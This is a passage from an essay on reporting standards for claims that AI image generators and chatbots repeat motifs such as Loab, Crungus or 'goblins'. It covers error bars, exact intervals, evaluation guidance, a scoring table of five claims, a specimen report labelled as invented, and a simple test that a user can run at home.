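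*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting every test score with the number of questions and the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary between samples. When questions come in related groups, the report should also give the number of groups. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the groups made the standard error about three times larger. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior under study. Goblin counts taken at a temperature of zero, for example, don't measure what ordinary users see.

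The usual formula for the standard error needs a large sample, and motif tests are often small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that with fewer than a few hundred data points, the formula usually produces error bars that are far too small. If a motif appears in one picture out of 20, the formula gives an interval from about −5 to 15 percent, while the exact binomial interval runs from 0.1 to 25 percent. If the motif appears in none of the 20, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the motif never appears.

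This advice was written for benchmarks, where others have already set the questions and correct answers, so it offers little help with defining a motif or accounting for the search that found it. Official guidance also focuses on benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft on choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

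The most detailed official advice on procedure is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define in advance what they want to measure and compare automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. If they adjust the test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a log would give readers most of what they need to know about a prompt search. However, the guide explicitly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a motif claim is about, and it doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

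The framework that Wu and colleagues propose for verbal tics is the closest to the ten items. They recommend keeping an exact record of the service, finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another, and treating each conversation as one unit. They also recommend reporting how much annotators agree and which cases they could not settle. They describe this as a measurement protocol, not a validated score.

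It has two main gaps for motif claims. It covers only text, so it doesn't address the traces that seeds leave in images. It also sets no rule for the number of patterns tried. A tester who finds 50 suspicious words in the first sample still has to correct for 50 tests in the second, or choose one word before looking at that sample.

### How five well-known claims score

The next table checks the public record of each claim, including later tests by other people, against the ten items. "Yes" means an outsider could look up the information, and "partly" means some of it is missing or imprecise. For text, the seeds entry describes how the answers were sampled.

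| | Loab | Crungus | "Secret language" | Default images | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and date | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Prompts and settings | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Seeds or sampling | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Every output | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Motif rule and coders | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Null model | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
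| Number of things tried | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Unit of analysis | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Interval | No | No | No | No | No |
| Confirmation | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

The scores measure reporting, so a claim can score well and still be weak. The default-image study has the most complete record, but all ten of its pictures came from a single seed, a weakness outsiders can spot only because Simonen and colleagues published the seed. Loab has the emptiest column, but the prompt may well produce her as often as Swanson believed.

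The goblin report differs from the default-image study in having strong evidence that readers mostly can't check. Its evidence is the strongest of the five because OpenAI could compare answers to the same task and follow the word through training. But the company gives percentages without the counts behind them. It reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, which would be convincing if that meant 20,000 of 30,000 mentions, but much less so if it meant two of three.

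Crungus is marked "partly" for its null model because "Krampus" served as an informal control, and "partly" for confirmation because other users tried the word but nobody published counts. The "secret language" is also marked "partly" for confirmation because Hilton tested it, but those tests lack counts too. OpenAI names "frog" as a word it checked and mostly cleared, but doesn't say how many words it checked in total.

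The two researchers who sorted the default images discussed their reasons as they went, so they made no independent judgments that could be used to calculate agreement. The large collection is public, but some filters ran during the download, so Simonen and colleagues don't know how many pictures the filters excluded.

None of the five claims comes with an interval, though Simonen and colleagues do warn against reading their 4.84 percent as the overall share of default images on Midjourney. A missing interval is the easiest omission to fix, because anyone can calculate one from the number of hits and the number of independent outputs. But for four of the five claims, the public record doesn't contain those two numbers in usable form.

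### A specimen report

The report below shows how the ten items fit together. The model, the pictures and all the results are invented.

> The data in this example report are invented. *Claim.* Pictures of streets in towns with made-up names show a person with a red umbrella more often than pictures of streets in real towns. *Discovery, March 2.* The tester ran Model M, version 2.1, on a home computer with 30 steps, a guidance scale of 7 and no negative prompt. The search covered 12 kinds of prompt, with 20 prompts of each kind and one random seed per prompt. A red umbrella appeared in 7 of the 20 pictures for made-up town names and in 9 of the other 220. The tester was not looking for particular motifs, so the number that might have attracted attention is unknown. None of these 240 pictures counts in the test. *Plan, posted on March 5.* A hit is an open umbrella, mostly red, in a person's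 hand. Café parasols do not count. A program will build 100 new names from a list of syllables and draw 100 real towns with names of similar length from a gazetteer. Each name will complete the prompt "a street in …" and get one picture with its own random seed. Two raters who do not know the claim will judge the 200 pictures in random order, without the prompts, and a third will settle disagreements. The null model is that both kinds of name are equally likely to give a hit. The claim passes if 9,999 shuffles of the labels "made-up" and "real" give a one-sided p-value below 1 percent. If the true rates are 20 and 5 percent, it has a nearly 80 percent chance of passing. If it fails, the tester will report the failure and will not draw another set. *Result, March 6.* The raters agreed on 194 of the 200 pictures (kappa 0.85). Made-up names gave 18 hits in 100 pictures (95 percent interval 11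 to 27 percent), and real names gave 5 in 100 (2 to 11 percent). The difference is 13 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 to 22. In 33 of the 9,999 shuffles, the "made-up" group had at least 18 hits, so the p-value is 0.34 percent and the claim passes. *Scope.* The unit of analysis is the prompt, with one picture each. The result applies only to this prompt wording, model version and group of settings, and it does not explain why the umbrellas appear. All 440 pictures, with their prompts and seeds, are online.

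The rate for made-up names fell from 35 percent in the discovery pictures to 18 percent in the test, as rates found by searching usually do. A tester who had planned for 35 percent might have made only 30 pictures of each kind and missed the effect.

The claim also has to be able to fail under the rule. If made-up names had produced 12 hits instead of 18, their rate would still be more than double that for real towns, but the p-value would be about 6 percent, and the tester would have to report that the claim did not pass. Without a threshold fixed in advance, the tester might be tempted to call 6 percent "suggestive" and make another hundred pictures.

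### Objections to asking for all this

In her first post about Loab, Swanson called the thread "a true horror story", and she later told Waite that Loab "isn't really haunted, of course". She never claimed to have done a study, so it would be silly to fault her for not supplying a null model. However, she also wrote in that first post that the AI had reproduced Loab more easily than most celebrities, and reporters repeated claims like that as facts about image generators. Anyone who does so is responsible for supporting them, even if the story began as entertainment. A reporter could at least have asked how many of the pictures didn't show Loab.

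Artists and hobbyists find strange things by playing, and a protocol would spoil that search. The ten items restrict only what people can claim afterward. Kapoor and colleagues also see value in research that starts from the data and forms its questions along the way, as long as the researchers disclose this. Keeping a record of the prompts takes little effort, since many programs save one automatically.

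Simonen and colleagues needed only a few sentences to disclose that they chose their 130 prompts partly for their tendency to produce default images. They first tried ambiguous words and e-mail addresses, but dropped them because they rarely gave default images. They also excluded random letters and emojis, which often gave default images, because people seldom type them hoping for a meaningful picture.

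Closed services are a more serious obstacle, because their users often can't see the seed or the exact version. Kapoor and colleagues treat such models as a gray area and let authors and referees decide whether the checklist is useful. A tester can still make a narrower claim. When an application hides the model behind it, Wu and colleagues recommend recording the application's name and the date. A report could then describe "40 separate requests to this app's picture tool on October 3, seeds not visible". That is evidence about one service on one day, so failing to find the motif in November would not refute it. Loab's model name is missing for a different reason: Swanson knew it and chose to withhold it.

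Only developers know what their users ask and what answers they get. Outsiders can count goblins in replies to their own prompts, but they can't tell how common those prompts are in real use. A company can't publish every output without exposing private conversations, but it could publish the number of responses and the number containing the word, for each version, personality and week. For studies of sensitive data, Kapoor and colleagues suggest publishing an artificial dataset that imitates the real one, so that others can at least check the analysis. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, ISED, acknowledges that developers, government agencies and independent researchers will differ in what they disclose, but still looks for principles that apply to all of them. Publishing the counts behind any reported percentage would be a modest first step.

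### What one person can do in an hour

An ordinary user who has noticed a recurring figure can't do everything in the specimen report, but a small test is within reach:

1. Write down in one sentence what counts as the motif.
2. Choose one control prompt of the same length, kind and style.
3. Shuffle 20 red and 20 black playing cards. Turn one over before each request, and use the suspect prompt for red and the control for black. If the service returns four pictures, keep only the one at the top left.
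4. Save all 40 pictures. Ask a friend who doesn't know the claim to judge them in shuffled order, without seeing the prompts.
5. Post both counts, both prompts, the name of the service, the date and all 40 pictures.

For a chatbot, each answer should come from a new conversation with memory switched off, so that earlier goblins can't lead to later ones. The same shuffling calculation as before gives the number of hits the suspect prompt needs for a one-sided p-value below 5 percent:

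| Hits in 20 control pictures | Hits needed in 20 suspect pictures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 |

A positive result shows only that these two prompts differ, possibly because of something odd about the control. The test is also unlikely to detect a weak effect. If the control never shows the motif, a prompt that produces it 40 percent of the time will reach five hits in about 95 percent of such tests, but one that produces it 10 percent of the time will do so in only about 4 percent. A user who gets three hits against none should therefore post those numbers and leave the question open for someone with more time.
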